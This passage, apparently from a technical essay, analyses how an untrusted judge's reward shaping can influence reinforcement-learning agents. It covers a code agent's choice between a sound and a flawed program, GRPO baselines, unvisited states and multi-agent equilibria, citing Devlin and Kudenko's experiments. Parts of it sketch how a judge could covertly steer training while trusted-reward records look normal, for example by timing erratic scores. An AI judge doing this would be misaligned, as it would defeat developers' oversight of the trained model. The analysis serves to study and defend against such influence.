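Both programs are worth 1, but a greedy agent never goes back to the sound one. If the agent keeps exploring, its estimate for the sound program also rises towards 1. The flawed program may still keep its lead, because the agent tries it more often and so its estimate rises faster. Swapping the judge's scores would lead the agent to the sound program instead. A good judge can therefore help in Rajan's flawed tasks, where a right fix and a wrong fix earn the same reward. However, the reward gives the agent no reason to keep the right fix.

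This kind of influence depends on the learning algorithm. When the judge's score is used as a policy-gradient baseline, it doesn't push the model towards either program on average, and in ordinary GRPO it cancels completely. A bonus for good reasoning among correct answers affects the model much more directly, because it changes the reward.

A baseline can still add noise, and noise can make a model settle by chance on one of two answers that earn the same reward. In principle, a judge that follows the model's progress could exploit this. While the model prefers the sound program, the judge could give extreme scores, which would make the updates erratic. Once the model has drifted towards the flawed program, the judge could switch to accurate scores. This possibility follows from the mathematics of the updates, not from an experiment.

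The judge may also affect what the agent does in situations that training rarely or never produced. An agent's return doesn't depend on what it would do in states it never reaches, so the trusted reward can't correct its behaviour there. How much influence the judge has depends on the form of the feedback:

- With a score for each state and a table of values, the judge adds the same amount to every action in an unvisited state, so its score doesn't favour any of them. If the agent has tried each action only once or twice, however, its estimates still depend heavily on the judge's scores for the states that followed.
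- With ratings of actions, the finished agent keeps adding the ratings to its learned values. In a state that training never reached, the learned values may all be zero, and then the ratings alone decide what the agent does.
- With a neural network, what the agent learned from the judge's scores in familiar states can carry over to unfamiliar ones.

The first two points follow directly from the update rules. The third is an inference from how neural networks generalise, and the size and direction of the effect are hard to predict.

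Developers can more easily detect a judge that slows learning than one that affects which of several equally rewarded policies the agent learns. They can record the trusted reward separately and see that the agent is improving slowly. But two policies with the same trusted return look the same on that record, even if one writes programs with a security flaw. To find the difference, developers need a test that the trusted reward doesn't include.

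### Several agents learning together

For a single agent, all optimal policies earn the same trusted return, so a judge that selects among them can't reduce it. With several agents, the judge's selection can lower their trusted returns. The agents may settle on any Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its policy alone, and some equilibria are worse than others for every agent.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, shaping lowers an agent's return by the potential of the starting state, whichever policy it follows, so the agent gains exactly as much from changing its policy as it would without shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum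 Stochastic Games*, also proved the converse, that if an added reward isn't potential-based, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibria.

Neither proof shows which equilibrium the agents will reach. Each agent's environment changes as the others learn, so the usual guarantee that Q-learning finds the best policy does not apply. Devlin and Kudenko showed that shaping is still equivalent to choosing initial Q-values when several agents learn together, and those values affect what all the agents experience.

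The test was a game with two agents. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe outcome worth 9 or to a second choice, where both agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe outcome is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Picking different actions is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better by taking the safe outcome.

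One set of potentials gave a high score to the state the agents reach by matching, and another gave the same score to the state they reach by failing to match. Devlin and Kudenko repeated each experiment 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

| Judge's feedback | Final episodes with the best outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | Usually 10 |
| Good potentials | 100% | 10 |
| Bad potentials | 0% | The safe 9 |
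| Bad scores added directly | Not the best outcome | A trusted reward of −10 |

With the bad potentials, the agents never settled on failing to match, even though the judge scored that outcome highest. The result was lower probably because the potentials encouraged early mismatches, which made the second choice look risky, so the first agent learned to avoid it. In the last row, the agents received 30 points directly for failing to match, which gave the worst outcome the highest reward in training.

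Agents trained with the bad potentials settled within 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 without shaping. A developer who looked only at how quickly training settled would have thought the bad judge was helping.

The loss in this game was 1 point out of 10, but the theorem doesn't limit how large it can be. Suppose two agents each earn 10 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both matching pairs are equilibria, so shaping preserves both. Once the agents have settled on B, neither can gain by switching alone, so they keep earning 1 instead of 10. A bad judge could steer them to B without breaking the guarantee, and it might need to influence only one of them. Devlin and Kudenko cite an earlier experiment in which one shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward, and they warn that shaping can also lead agents to a worse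 one.
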